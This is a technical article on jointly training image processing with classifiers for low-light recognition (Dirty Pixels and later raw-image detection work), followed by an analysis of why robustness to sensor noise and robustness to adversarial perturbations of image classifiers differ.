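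In a raw image, noise grows with brightness, and its standard deviation is √(αu + σ²) at brightness u. The remedy is a curve that is steep in the shadows and flatter in the highlights, so that it stretches small noise and compresses large noise. In the notation of the camera model, the generalised Anscombe transform is

f(y) = (2/α) · √(αy + ⅜α² + σ²)

The slope of this curve at brightness u is 1/√(αu + ⅜α² + σ²), almost exactly one divided by the noise's standard deviation. Multiplying the noise by the slope therefore gives a standard deviation close to 1 at every brightness.

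Take α = 0.01 and σ = 0.02 again. Before the transform, a pixel at 0.1 has noise of 0.037 and a pixel at 0.5 has noise of 0.073. The transform moves the two pixels to 7.6 and 14.7, and both now have noise of about 1. Black moves to 4.2 and white to 20.4, so the whole range from black to white spans only 16 standard deviations of noise. The approximation becomes poor when pixels hold only one or two electrons. (The article prints the simpler formula 2√(x + ⅜), which applies to a pure Poisson count, although the inverse printed below it does subtract σ².)

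The network then divides the picture by its largest value to bring it back into the range from 0 to 1. In a picture whose largest value is 20.4, the noise shrinks to about 0.05. The network receives this noise level as an extra input, so it does not have to estimate it from the picture.

The next stage looks for a clean colour picture x that agrees with the measurements and also looks like a plausible scene. As an optimisation problem, this is

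minimise ½‖y′ − Ax‖² + r(x)

where y′ is the transformed raw image and A reproduces what the lens and colour filters do. The term r(x) is large for implausible pictures. Nobody knows a good formula for r, so the researchers let a neural network take its place.

The network solves the problem in rounds of two steps:

1. A U-Net, a type of neural network that processes a picture at several resolutions and recombines the results, adjusts the current estimate to make it more plausible. Call the result v.
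2. A fixed formula pulls v back towards the measurements. Where the sensor recorded a colour, the new value is (y′ + γv)/(1 + γ). Where it did not, the value stays at v.

The number γ sets how much weight the U-Net's estimate gets relative to the sensor's measurement. If the sensor measured 0.60 and the U-Net estimates 0.50, the new value is 0.55 with γ = 1 and 0.58 with γ = 0.25.

An ordinary optimisation program would repeat such steps until the picture stopped changing. Diamond and colleagues instead "unroll" the procedure by fixing the number of rounds and treating each round as a few layers of one long neural network, with a separate U-Net for each round. Because every step is differentiable, a training program can calculate how a small change in any U-Net would affect the final output.

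The output of the last round goes through an inverse transform and then into a classifier, so the final output is a list of label probabilities. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label. The loss does not compare the intermediate picture with the clean photograph, so training changes the denoiser only in ways that help the classifier.

For this reason the intermediate picture scores poorly on the usual measures of image quality. The most common one is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 is

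PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / mean squared error)

A higher peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) means a closer pixel-by-pixel match to the original photograph. PSNR counts every departure from the original as an error, including harmless or useful ones. For example, brightening every pixel by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 lowers the PSNR to 20 decibels without hiding anything in the picture. The joint network's pictures scored lower than conventionally processed ones on both PSNR and structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns of contrast. Based on example pictures, Diamond and colleagues hypothesize that the network strengthens contrast around the object and removes noise from smooth areas.

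The design can produce good images. When the researchers trained the same Anscombe network to match clean long exposures, with no classifier attached, it reached a PSNR of 29.14 decibels on a public set of dark photographs, compared with 28.88 for a learned image signal processor (ISP) that Chen and colleagues published in 2018. The joint version's low PSNR therefore comes from its training objective.

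### Photographs from a real phone

The fine-tuned and joint systems were both trained on simulated noise. To test them on real noise, Diamond and colleagues photographed objects with the rear camera of a Google Pixel phone at about 3 and 6 lux. They also tested the systems trained for 6 lux on the 3 lux photographs, and vice versa.

| Top-1 accuracy on real photographs | Unchanged Inception-v4 | Fine-tuned | Joint |
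|---|---|---|---|
| 3 lux photographs, trained for 3 lux | 20.14% | 37.32% | 44.43% |
| 3 lux photographs, trained for 6 lux | 20.14% | 21.56% | 31.64% |
| 6 lux photographs, trained for 6 lux | 30.07% | 46.01% | 48.28% |
| 6 lux photographs, trained for 3 lux | 30.07% | 30.53% | 45.29% |

At the matching light level, both trained systems clearly beat the unchanged classifier, and the joint network scored highest. Training on simulated noise helped with real noise from a phone, even though the researchers had not used that phone's noise for the simulation. This is the study's best evidence that the camera model captures some features of real noise.

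Fine-tuning at one light level hardly helped at the other, even though the two differ only by a factor of two. The fine-tuned classifier's advantage over the unchanged one shrank from 17 points to 1 on the 3 lux photographs and from 16 points to half a point on the 6 lux photographs. In the last case, its top-5 accuracy was below the unchanged classifier's (50.91% against 53.17%). The fine-tuned classifier had apparently adapted to one strength of noise rather than to noise in general.

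The joint network transferred better between light levels, but not equally in both directions. The version trained for 3 lux lost only 3 points on the brighter photographs compared with the version trained for them, while the version trained for 6 lux lost 13 points on the darker ones. If this network could be trained for only one light level, the darker one would be the better choice.

The real photographs were also much harder to classify than the simulated ones. At 3 lux, the unchanged classifier scored 45.54% on simulated photographs and 20.14% on real ones taken at roughly the same light level. At 6 lux, it scored 63.57% and 30.07%. Diamond and colleagues saw the same problem in a later set of Pixel photographs and suggested that everyday objects look different from those in ImageNet, where photographers tend to frame them well. This is probably part of the reason, but the results include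 no well-lit photographs of the same objects, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from unfamiliar objects and how much from errors in the simulated noise.

### What changed in the 2021 version

For the journal version, Diamond and colleagues added the colour mosaic to the simulation. They replaced Inception-v4 with MobileNet, a much smaller classifier designed for phones, because they wanted to train many versions from scratch. Even a reduced set of experiments with Inception-v4 had taken a month of training. They left lens blur out of the main experiments, so the evidence on blur still comes from the 2017 table.

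They also added training and test sets with mixed lighting, drawing each picture's light level at random from 2 to 20 lux or from 2 to 200 lux. Mixed lighting is closer to what a phone encounters, and it addresses the failure of the crossed test.

The comparisons included two conventional ISPs that an expert had tuned by hand for pleasing pictures: the hardware ISP of the Movidius Myriad 2 chip and the photo program Darktable. The table shows top-1 accuracy for the main systems.

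| System | 3 lux | 6 lux | 2–20 lux | 2–200 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myriad 2 ISP, unchanged MobileNet-v1 | 0.22% | 1.69% | 9.12% | 17.78% |
| Myriad 2 ISP, fine-tuned MobileNet-v1 | 23.52% | 36.11% | 17.31% | 21.75% |
| Learned ISP of 2018, fine-tuned MobileNet-v1 | 29.89% | 36.20% | 14.38% | 20.23% |
| No ISP, MobileNet-v1 trained from scratch | 23.53% | 32.65% | 35.16% | 42.65% |
| No ISP, MobileNet-v2 trained from scratch | 27.87% | 36.80% | 36.32% | 38.56% |
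| Joint Anscombe network and MobileNet-v1 | 30.50% | 43.63% | 40.87% | 48.46% |

In the 2021 test, an unchanged classifier behind a conventional ISP scored close to the 0.1% expected from random guessing at 3 lux. In the 2017 test, the unchanged Inception-v4 scored 45.54% at the same nominal light level. The two tests used different classifiers, colour mosaics and processing, so it's impossible to tell which difference caused the gap. The 2021 table also has no noise-free column, so the accuracy each system lost to noise can't be calculated.

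The joint network had the highest score in every column. It led the learned ISP by only 0.6 points at 3 lux but by more than 26 points with mixed lighting, where it also led the better of the classifiers without an ISP by 5 to 6 points. It had only slightly more parameters than MobileNet-v1 alone (4.28 million compared with 4.23 million), but it did about 56% more computation. MobileNet-v2 had 6.9 million parameters and still scored lower, so size alone does not explain the lead.

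Diamond and colleagues also concluded that a classifier trained directly on noisy pictures without an ISP does better than one fine-tuned on an ISP's output. They counted three wins in four settings, but the win at 3 lux is effectively a tie, at 23.53% against 23.52%. The large differences are all in mixed lighting. Oddly, the classifier fine-tuned behind the Myriad 2 ISP did worse on the range from 2 to 20 lux than at 3 lux, although most of that range is brighter. The more varied lighting can't fully explain this, because the classifier without an ISP improved by 12 points between the same two settings. The classifiers behind an ISP also started from pretrained weights, while those without one started from scratch, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ISP.

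Diamond and colleagues also tried adjusting the ISP's settings automatically, which might have been a fairer test of conventional processing. They used a 2019 method by Tseng and colleagues that trains a neural network to imitate an ISP, then uses the imitation to search for better settings. They gave the method 10,000 outputs from an ARM Mali-C71 ISP with 31 adjustable settings. The imitation was inaccurate on very noisy pictures, and the search returned settings outside the range the hardware accepts. ARM had not designed the ISP for such dark scenes.

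The journal version also has a larger set of real photographs, 1,103 Pixel captures from 40 ImageNet classes. Diamond and colleagues filled the frame with each object, then shrank the photograph by keeping only some of its pixels. This left the noise in each remaining pixel unchanged but made lens blur negligible. All the trained systems learned from simulated pictures at 2 to 200 lux.

| System | Top-1 | Top-5 |
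|---|---|---|
| Pixel's own ISP, unchanged MobileNet-v1 | 1.4% | 14.1% |
| No ISP, MobileNet-v1 | 27.03% | 52.45% |
| No ISP, MobileNet-v2 | 26.92% | 56.45% |
| Joint network without the Anscombe transform | 28.53% | 54.25% |
| Anscombe transform with one large U-Net instead of the unrolled rounds | 28.80% | 55.20% |
| Full joint network | 33.13% | 58.36% |

Removing either the transform or the unrolled rounds lowered the score by more than 4 points, leaving a system less than 2 points better than a plain MobileNet. The two parts seem to work best together. With 1,103 pictures, each score has a sampling error of about 1.4 points, and more if several pictures show the same object. The 6-point lead over MobileNet-v1 is therefore fairly secure, but these scores can't show which of the two reduced versions is better.

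### What "3 lux" means in these tests

Readers can't convert the light levels in these tables into noise levels, because Diamond and colleagues do not print α and σ for each lux level. They say only that they computed the parameters for each light level from their noise curves, which are labeled by ISO (100, 800 and 3200). Converting lux to α also requires the shutter time, aperture and pixel size. A camera that doubles its shutter time at 3 lux collects as many photons as it would at 6 lux with the original shutter time, and the unchanged Inception-v4 would gain 18 points. The researchers released their calibration data with the code, so the missing values may be recoverable.

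The real photographs raise a similar problem. For the set of 1,103, the article gives an ISO of 8000 and an exposure time of "1/10000", presumably in seconds. With a pixel one micrometre wide and an f/1.8 lens, the formula for photon counts gives about one photon per green pixel at 200 lux. Larger pixels would collect a few more, but at 2 lux nearly every pixel would still be empty. The stated range of 1 to 200 lux therefore probably describes the light in which a normal exposure would be equally noisy, not the actual light in the room. This would fit Diamond and colleagues' statement that the photographs "approximately" correspond to these levels.

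The simulated camera also combines two phones, but this matters less than the missing parameters because lens blur and sensor noise are separate parts of the model. The light levels in the 2017 table are best treated as relative noise levels.

A more serious weakness is that the simulation starts from finished ImageNet pictures. The camera model requires brightness values proportional to light, but these pictures have already gone through tone mapping, noise reduction and JPEG compression. Tone mapping brightens the shadows, so treating the finished values as light gives dark areas too many photons.

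Adding sensor noise directly to a finished picture can make the shadows too clean and the highlights too noisy. For example, with α = 0.01, σ = 0.02 and a simple tone curve that raises each brightness to the power 1/2.2, a dark area with a finished brightness of 0.2 corresponds to a light level of only 0.029. A camera that recorded that light and then applied the tone curve would produce noise of roughly 0.08 in the finished picture, while adding noise directly gives 0.049. In a white area, adding noise directly gives 0.10 instead of about 0.05, ignoring clipping. The effect on accuracy depends on where in the picture the useful detail lies.

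### Undoing the processing before adding noise

Later researchers corrected this by first turning the finished picture back into an approximate raw image. Cui, Qi and colleagues (2022) did this in *Multitask AET with Orthogonal Tangent Regularity for Dark Object Detection* to train an object detector, a program that draws a box around each object and names it. They inverted the tone curve, the colour conversion and the white balance, darkened the result, and added shot noise and read noise. Then they reapplied the processing to get a finished dark picture. They left out the colour mosaic because pictures from the internet come from many cameras with different processing.

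Cui and colleagues also defined "dark" differently from Diamond and colleagues, who kept the picture's brightness constant and raised the noise. Cui and colleagues multiplied the light by a random factor between 0.01 and 1, usually near 0.1, and did not restore the brightness afterwards, so their detector had to handle pictures that were both dim and noisy.

During training, the detector also had to estimate how the program had degraded each picture, including the darkening factor and the white balance. The idea is that a network able to recognise the effects of poor light will learn features that still work in it. An extra penalty discouraged the network from using the same features for both tasks, by pushing the directions in which the features affect the two outputs towards right angles.

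Researchers score object detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms and has a maximum of 100%. The detector YOLOv3 scored 80.2% on Pascal VOC, a standard set of well-lit photographs. On simulated dark copies, it scored 71.2% to 72.9% when one of three programs brightened them first. Ordinary training on simulated dark pictures gave 76.4%, and the full method gave 78.8%.

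The results on real photographs are less favourable to the simulation. ExDark contains 7,363 pictures taken in conditions from twilight to near darkness. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned every detector on 80% of them and tested on the rest. They also fine-tuned every detector on DARK FACE, a set of 6,000 dark pictures of faces, keeping 600 for testing.

| Detector, before fine-tuning on real dark pictures | ExDark mAP | DARK FACE mAP |
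|---|---|---|
| Trained on normal pictures | 62.7% | 48.3% |
| Trained on normal pictures, best brightening program | 72.0% | 54.2% |
| Trained on simulated dark pictures | 71.6% | 54.0% |
| Full method | 74.0% | 55.8% |

Training on simulated dark pictures added 9 points on ExDark, even though the detector was then fine-tuned on thousands of real dark pictures. But a brightening program did just as well. Simulated training had beaten the best such program by 3.5 points on simulated pictures, and that lead disappeared on real ones. Part of the lead probably came from testing with the same simulator that produced the training pictures, and the fine-tuning on real pictures may also have evened out the differences. The full method kept a lead of about 2 points on both real collections.

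### Raw images in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has moved from classification to object detection and from simulated pictures to real raw photographs. One common test collection, LOD, contains 2,230 raw images taken in low light with a Canon EOS 5D Mark IV, a large professional camera. Using raw photographs avoids treating finished pictures as if they were the light reaching the sensor, but these tests can't show the same scene at six controlled noise levels.

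The central idea of *Dirty Pixels* was to train the image processing for the task instead of for human viewers, and this has become a standard approach. *Dark-ISP* (Guo, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trains a small ISP together with a detector. One part of the ISP handles white balance and colour with a matrix that it adjusts for each pixel. Another builds a tone curve by mixing a few fixed polynomial curves in proportions that also vary from pixel to pixel. The detector's loss trains both parts, much as the classification loss trained the Anscombe network. Guo and colleagues report better detection than earlier methods on two real datasets and one synthetic one.

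Their comparison methods are also relevant to the claim that conventional ISPs harm recognition. On LOD, a standard detector reached an mAP of 63.6% with images from the default ISP and 59.7% with raw images that had only undergone colour interpolation. A larger version scored 67.3% and 65.1%. Conventional processing helped here, whereas it had hurt or made little difference in most of the 2021 comparisons. Two factors would favour an ISP here. The Canon images are probably much less noisy than those from a simulated phone at 3 lux, and the detector was trained on ordinary processed images before it was trained on LOD.

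The number of brightness levels mattered more than the choice of processing. The default ISP scored about 8 points higher with the full raw data than with eight-bit RGB input. An eight-bit file has only 256 levels, and a dark scene uses the lowest few, so rounding can erase differences that the sensor recorded. *Dirty Pixels* could not test this because its simulated scenes started as eight-bit ImageNet files.

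Learned ISPs also need fewer computing resources than before. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) describes one with about 3,000 parameters that processes a 3840 by 2160 pixel image in under 27 milliseconds. By comparison, the Anscombe network added about 50,000 parameters to MobileNet.

Researchers still disagree about whether a network should produce an ordinary-looking picture. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ILLRAW*, argue that learned ISPs force a detector to work with steps designed for human eyes, such as tone mapping and white balance, and that nobody has shown these steps to be best for machines. They replace only the detector's first layer with one that takes raw data. The new layer estimates which areas are bright or dark and treats green pixels separately from red and blue ones, because green pixels usually receive more light and saturate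 sooner. They report their strongest results in dark exposures.

They do not recommend simply feeding raw images to an existing detector, which they say usually lowers accuracy. Existing designs suit processed images, and most detectors start from weights trained on ImageNet. Their own detector gained substantially from those weights, even though it never receives a processed image.

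## Why sensor noise and adversarial perturbation test different things

A classifier can do well against sensor noise and badly against adversarial perturbations, or the reverse, because the two differ in how they arise, how large they are and how testers count errors.

### Five differences

Sensor noise depends only on α, σ and the brightness of the scene, so a tester can use the same noisy pictures for any number of classifiers.

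An adversary computes the perturbation from the classifier itself, so a different network would lead to a different perturbation. Attacks do carry over between networks to some extent. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, attacked a standard network with projected gradient descent (PGD). The network kept almost none of its clean accuracy when they computed the attack on the network itself (a white-box attack), but kept 73% when they computed it on a different network.

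The two tests also score errors differently. Suppose a classifier mislabels each photograph in one out of every thousand noise draws. A noise test averages over draws, so the classifier scores 99.9%. An adversarial test counts a photograph as wrong if any permitted change causes an error, so the same classifier scores 0% if the adversary's limit permits those rare harmful changes.

Sensor noise is also much larger than most attacks. With α = 0.01 and σ = 0.02, the noise in a mid-grey pixel has a standard deviation of 0.073. A mid-grey colour picture with 150,528 values then moves an L2 distance of about 28, and two thirds of its values change by more than 8/255, a common L-infinity limit for attacks. The noisy picture is therefore outside the range that an 8/255 test covers, so even a perfect score on that test would not guarantee anything about the model's output on it.

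Gulshad and Smeulders (2021), in *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, adjusted an adversarial attack, Gaussian noise and blur until each lowered a classifier's accuracy by about 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs with ten labels. The mean squared change was 0.02 for the attack, 11.79 for the noise and 18.2 for the blur, evidently on a scale from 0 to 255. The square roots of these figures give a typical change of 3.4 brightness steps for the noise and 0.14 for the attack, a ratio of about 24.

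Finally, sensor noise changes from frame to frame. If a classifier mislabels a scene in 20% of independent noise draws, a majority vote over five frames is wrong only about 6% of the time. Averaging the five frames before classification also helps, because it cuts the noise's standard deviation by more than half. Neither method removes lens blur or an attack that is the same in every frame. However, an attack placed in the scene must still work after the camera adds noise and blur.

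### The difference for a linear classifier

A linear classifier is simple enough to work out both kinds of robustness exactly. It chooses between two labels by computing a weighted sum of the pixel values:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The label is correct if the score is positive and wrong if it is negative. The margin m is the clean photograph's score, so any change that lowers the score by more than m causes an error.

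An adversary with an L2 limit should change each value in proportion to its weight and in the opposite direction, because that lowers the score fastest for a given L2 size. An adversary with an L-infinity limit should change every value by the full permitted amount, again against the sign of its weight. The smallest changes that reach the boundary between the two labels are

smallest L2 attack: m / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ = √(w₁² + … + wₙ²)

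smallest L-infinity attack: m / ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + … + |wₙ|

Sensor noise adds an independent error to each value, with mean 0 and variance αxᵢ + σ². Each error counts wᵢ times in the score, so the score varies around m with standard deviation

S = √( Σᵢ wᵢ² (αxᵢ + σ²) )

A sum of many small independent errors is close to Gaussian, so

probability of an error ≈ Q(m / S)

Q(z) is the chance that a Gaussian random number lies more than z standard deviations above its mean. Q(1) is 16%, Q(2) is 2.3% and Q(3) is 0.13%. The formula ignores clipping.

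For example, suppose a picture has 150,528 values, every weight is +1 or −1, and a shift of 1/255 in every value is just enough to remove the margin m. Then m = 150,528/255 ≈ 590 and ‖w‖ = √150,528 ≈ 388. The table compares the attack with noise of equal strength in every pixel.

| Change | Typical change per value | L2 size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest attack | 0.0039 | 1.5 | Reaches the boundary every time |
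| Camera noise, mid-grey picture, α = 0.01, σ = 0.02 | 0.073 | 28 | Errs in about 1 draw in 10⁹⁵ |
| Stronger noise | 0.76 | 295 | Errs in 2.3% of draws |
| Very strong noise | 1.52 | 590 | Errs in 16% of draws |

Camera noise moves this picture almost 19 times as far as the attack does and practically never causes an error. For noise to cause errors in 2.3% of draws, its standard deviation must be about 0.76, which is 194 times the shift the attacker uses. People could recognise little in such a picture, because the whole range from black to white is only 1.

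The attack is so much more efficient because all its contributions to the score have the same sign, so their sum grows in proportion to the number of values n. The contributions of random noise have mixed signs and mostly cancel, so their sum grows only with √n.

The size of this gap depends on how the classifier spreads its weights. Suppose only 100 of the 150,528 values have a weight of +1 or −1, the rest have a weight of 0, and the margin is 100/255. The smallest L-infinity attack is still 1/255, but noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 causes errors in 2.3% of draws. That standard deviation is five times the attacker's shift, instead of 194 times. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) gives a similar result for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights, whose robustness to random noise is about √n times the distance to the boundary. The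 condition matters because random weights are spread widely, so no handful of pixels determines the label.

### Why real networks fail at lower noise levels

Real classifiers make many errors at noise levels far below 0.76. Inception-v4, for instance, lost 35 points of accuracy on the simulated 3 lux pictures, which were still recognisable.

Much of the explanation is that real networks have much smaller margins than the example. When the noise is equally strong in every pixel, the error probability simplifies to Q(d/s), where d is the L2 distance to the boundary and s is the noise's standard deviation. The classifier then mislabels 2.3% of noisy draws when s is half of d. The example has d = 1.5, but Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) found a wrong label only 0.19 away from one photograph of a panda in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. Spread evenly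 over 150,528 values, that distance changes each value by about an eighth of a brightness step. With a flat boundary at this distance, noise with a standard deviation of only about 0.1 would produce the same error rate.

A classifier with 1,000 labels also has up to 999 boundaries around each photograph, and noise causes an error if it pushes the photograph across any of them. Margins vary between photographs, so accuracy on a test set starts to fall once the noise is strong enough to cause errors on those with the smallest margins.

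Networks are not linear, which probably makes noise more harmful. Many of them replace negative numbers with 0 between layers. Errors that average 0 before this step have a positive average after it, just as clipping raises the average brightness of a black pixel. These shifts can point the same way in many parts of the network and add up instead of cancelling.

Demosaicing and noise reduction can have a similar effect because they mix neighbouring pixels, which makes their errors alike. If nine neighbouring values have the same weight and share one error, that error typically changes the score three times as much as nine independent errors of the same size.

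### Blur as a systematic shift

Lens blur has no random part. If u is the blurred picture, blur changes the score by a fixed amount

B = Σᵢ wᵢ (uᵢ − xᵢ)

and the probability of an error with both blur and noise is about Q((m + B) / S), with the noise in S calculated from the blurred picture. B is negative when the classifier relies on fine detail that the blur removes. Drawing the noise again and averaging the results doesn't change it.

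In the example with 150,528 values, camera noise alone practically never causes an error. Blur that removes 95% of the margin doesn't cause an error alone either, because the score is still positive. But the remaining margin is only about one standard deviation of the noise, so blur and noise together cause an error in roughly 15% of draws.

Noise matters most when something else has already reduced a photograph's margin. This may be why noise and periphery blur together lower accuracy in the simulated phone test by more than the sum of their separate losses.

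Blur, like an attack, pushes the score in a definite direction, but nobody chose that direction to harm the classifier. It may have very little effect on a classifier that relies on outlines. Clipping also has a systematic effect, raising each black pixel by 0.008 on average when σ = 0.02, which is twice the shift that the attacker needs in the example. This lowers the score only if the weights on the black pixels are mostly negative. If their signs are evenly mixed, the effects on the score nearly cancel.

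### Random directions and worst directions

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended the comparison to nonlinear classifiers in *Robustness of classifiers*. They compared the distance from a photograph to a different label in a random direction with the shortest such distance in any direction.

In a space with a large number of dimensions, n, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction chosen beforehand. Typically only about 1/√n of a random step's length moves the image towards the classifier's decision boundary, so the step has to be about √n times as long as the shortest step that reaches the boundary. For the ImageNet classifiers that Fawzi and colleagues tested, √n is about 400. In their illustration, random noise strong enough to make a classifier label a cauliflower an "artichoke" is clearly visible, but the worst-case change that produces the same wrong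 label is not.

They also studied an adversary that can only combine r randomly chosen patterns of pixel changes. Its smallest successful change is about √(n/r) times that of an unrestricted adversary. If r is 1% of n, the factor is only 10. A change can therefore be mostly random and still be too small to notice, as long as the adversary controls a small part of it.

Fawzi and colleagues tested this rule on four combinations of classifier and data set, with 1,000 photographs for each. They divided the measured ratio by √(n/r), so a perfect prediction would give 1. With r at 1% of n, the average was 1.04 for VGG-19, a large ImageNet classifier, and 1.10 for LeNet, a small one, on CIFAR-10. They also restricted the adversary to adding faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in various positions and sizes. The altered photograph looked the same as the original, but the classifier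 labelled it a pineapple.

Their proof requires an almost flat boundary, with flatness measured by the radius of the largest ball that touches the boundary from one side without crossing it. For purely random noise, this radius must be at least 5n times the distance from the photograph to the boundary, or about 750,000 times when n is 150,528. Plots of real boundaries led them to think the condition holds when r is about a thousandth of n, which requires a radius of only about 5,000 times that distance. The √n rule for purely random noise is therefore less well supported for real networks than the rule for an adversary with limited freedom.

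### One set of errors

Ford and colleagues argue that errors under noise and adversarial examples are two signs of the same problem. They define the error set as all the pictures a classifier gets wrong. A noise test measures how often random changes to a clean photograph produce a picture in this set, while an adversarial test measures how close the photograph is to the set.

For a linear classifier, one number determines the other. The error set is a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat boundary. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ causes an error with probability μ, the distance to the boundary is

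d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share μ of the area to its left. This is the formula μ = Q(d/σ) solved for d.

Suppose the boundary is flat and the classifier has a 1% error rate in noise with σ = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the boundary is at an L2 distance of 0.23. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so this noise moves it a distance of about 0.1 · √3,072 = 5.5. The classifier is right on 99% of random changes of that size, but a well-chosen change 24 times smaller causes an error. On this argument, a flat boundary and a small error rate in noise are enough for a network to have adversarial examples.

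Ford and colleagues then tested whether real networks behave this way. For each test photograph, they found the noise level at which the classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong, and used PGD to search for the nearest error. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers trained normally or on noisy pictures, and a CIFAR-10 classifier trained against attacks. Most photographs fell close to the straight line the formula predicts. The classifier trained against attacks deviated most, and its nearest errors were farther away than its noise results implied.

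In the panda photograph, noise with σ = 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of draws. From that rate, the formula predicts a distance of 0.25 to the "miniature poodle" boundary, and the search found it at 0.19. A search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. How often noise produces a particular wrong label predicts the distance to that label's boundary, but another label's boundary can be much closer.

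### A bound for any classifier

Ford and colleagues also apply the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for error sets of any shape. It implies that, among all sets that contain a noisy picture with a given probability, a half-space has the largest median distance from the noisy pictures. So if a share μ of noisy pictures are errors, and μ is below one half, at least half of the noisy pictures lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, this distance is again 0.23.

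The argument also applies to the Poisson-Gaussian model if one treats the electron counts as Gaussian. Dividing each pixel's error by its own standard deviation makes the noise equally strong everywhere, so the theorem applies. Converting back to brightness multiplies distances by at most the largest standard deviation in the picture, which is 0.102 for α = 0.01 and σ = 0.02. Therefore, if camera noise causes errors in 1% of a photograph's noisy versions, at least half of those versions lie within 0.24 of an error. Clipping doesn't weaken this conclusion, because it never moves two pictures farther apart.

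If a classifier has even a small error rate in a camera test, an adversary could fool it by slightly changing many of the noisy pictures. The theorem applies only to those noisy pictures. The prediction for the clean photograph they came from depends on the boundary being nearly flat.

The reverse inference is much weaker, because a noise test can't measure small enough error rates. For half of the noisy pictures to be at least a distance of 1 from any error when σ is 0.1, the error rate must be below Q(10), about 8 in 10²⁴. Even if a tester drew noise for one photograph 50,000 times, instead of the usual once, and saw no errors, this would show only that a flat boundary is probably more than about 0.4 away.

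Real networks have far higher error rates than these. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on pictures with noise of σ = 0.15. It correctly labelled 99.9% of the noisy training pictures, but only 77.5% of new pictures with the same noise.

They also report an exception to their argument. On MNIST, a collection of black-and-white handwritten digits, a network trained against attacks resisted small L-infinity changes but did worse than an ordinary network in noise. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, it scored 78.2%, while the ordinary network scored 96.9%. When random black pixels covered part of the digit, it scored 27.5% and the ordinary network scored 81.4%. The attack-trained network apparently learned to round each value to black or white. Rounding removes most small changes, but a large change can push a value across the threshold. Photographs have many intermediate shades, so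 rounding is less useful for them.

Ford and colleagues suggest using noise as a quick check on proposed defences. They tested several earlier defences for ImageNet classifiers, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. These defences had seemed to work only because they disrupted the gradients that an attack follows, and a better attack defeated them. The check can also wrongly flag a defence that works, as it did with the MNIST network, whose resistance to small L-infinity changes was real.

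### Training on noise, testing with attacks

If both kinds of error come from the same set, training against one should help with the other. Laugros and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18, a medium-sized network, on ImageNet photographs grouped into birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish. They trained one version on ten common perturbations, including Gaussian noise, blur, loss of contrast and rotation. They trained another with adversarial training, which repeatedly alters the training images to fool the network and teaches it the correct labels for the altered images.

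Each network's score is its accuracy on changed pictures divided by its accuracy on clean ones, so a score of 1 means no loss. The maximum amount the attacks could shift each pixel value ranged from 1 to 13 brightness steps.

| Test | Standard training | Trained on ten perturbations | Trained on PGD attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Loss of contrast | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
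| Average of ten perturbations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| White-box PGD attack | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

Training on perturbations nearly eliminated the losses from noise and blur but gave almost no protection against the attack. This is the clearest evidence here that a classifier can pass a noise test and fail an adversarial one.

Other experiments found some benefit. Ford and colleagues report that training on Gaussian noise moderately improved resistance to small attacks. Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders found a much larger effect in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness* (2020). They used five collections of photographs and set every perturbation, including the attack, to lower a standard classifier's accuracy by 10 points. After training on any one of six natural perturbations, classifiers of birds and cars recovered all the accuracy lost to the attack. On two other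 collections, the loss shrank to 2 or 3 points.

The strength of the attack probably explains most of this disagreement. An attack that lowers a standard classifier's accuracy by 10 points is very mild. In the later CIFAR-10 measurements by Gulshad and Smeulders, such an attack changed a typical value by only 0.14 brightness steps. Laugros and colleagues used attacks that removed nearly all of the standard network's accuracy. Training on noise may well push the boundary outward far enough to stop a tiny attack but not a stronger one.

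### Training on attacks, testing with noise and blur

Laugros and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent, because adversarial training left the average score over ten perturbations at 0.85. But individual scores changed a lot. Adversarial training raised the scores for noise and blur almost as much as training on those perturbations did, and lowered the scores for contrast, brightness and shifted pictures. Noise and blur are the two effects in the camera model, so the results show considerable transfer to a low-light test. But the scores are relative to each network's own clean accuracy, which adversarial training often lowers, so the gain in absolute accuracy may be smaller.

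Ford and colleagues report absolute accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a public set of CIFAR-10 images with common corruptions at five severity levels. The table shows accuracy averaged over the levels.

| Corruption | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% |
| Defocus blur | 85.5% | 83.5% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3% | 82.1% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% |
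| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% |
| All corruptions | 76.3% | 80.9% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy under shot noise by more than 23 points, although the network had never trained on random noise. Training directly on Gaussian noise with σ up to 0.1 did better, at 91.8%. For blur, accuracy rose by 7 points under Gaussian blur but fell slightly under defocus and motion blur.

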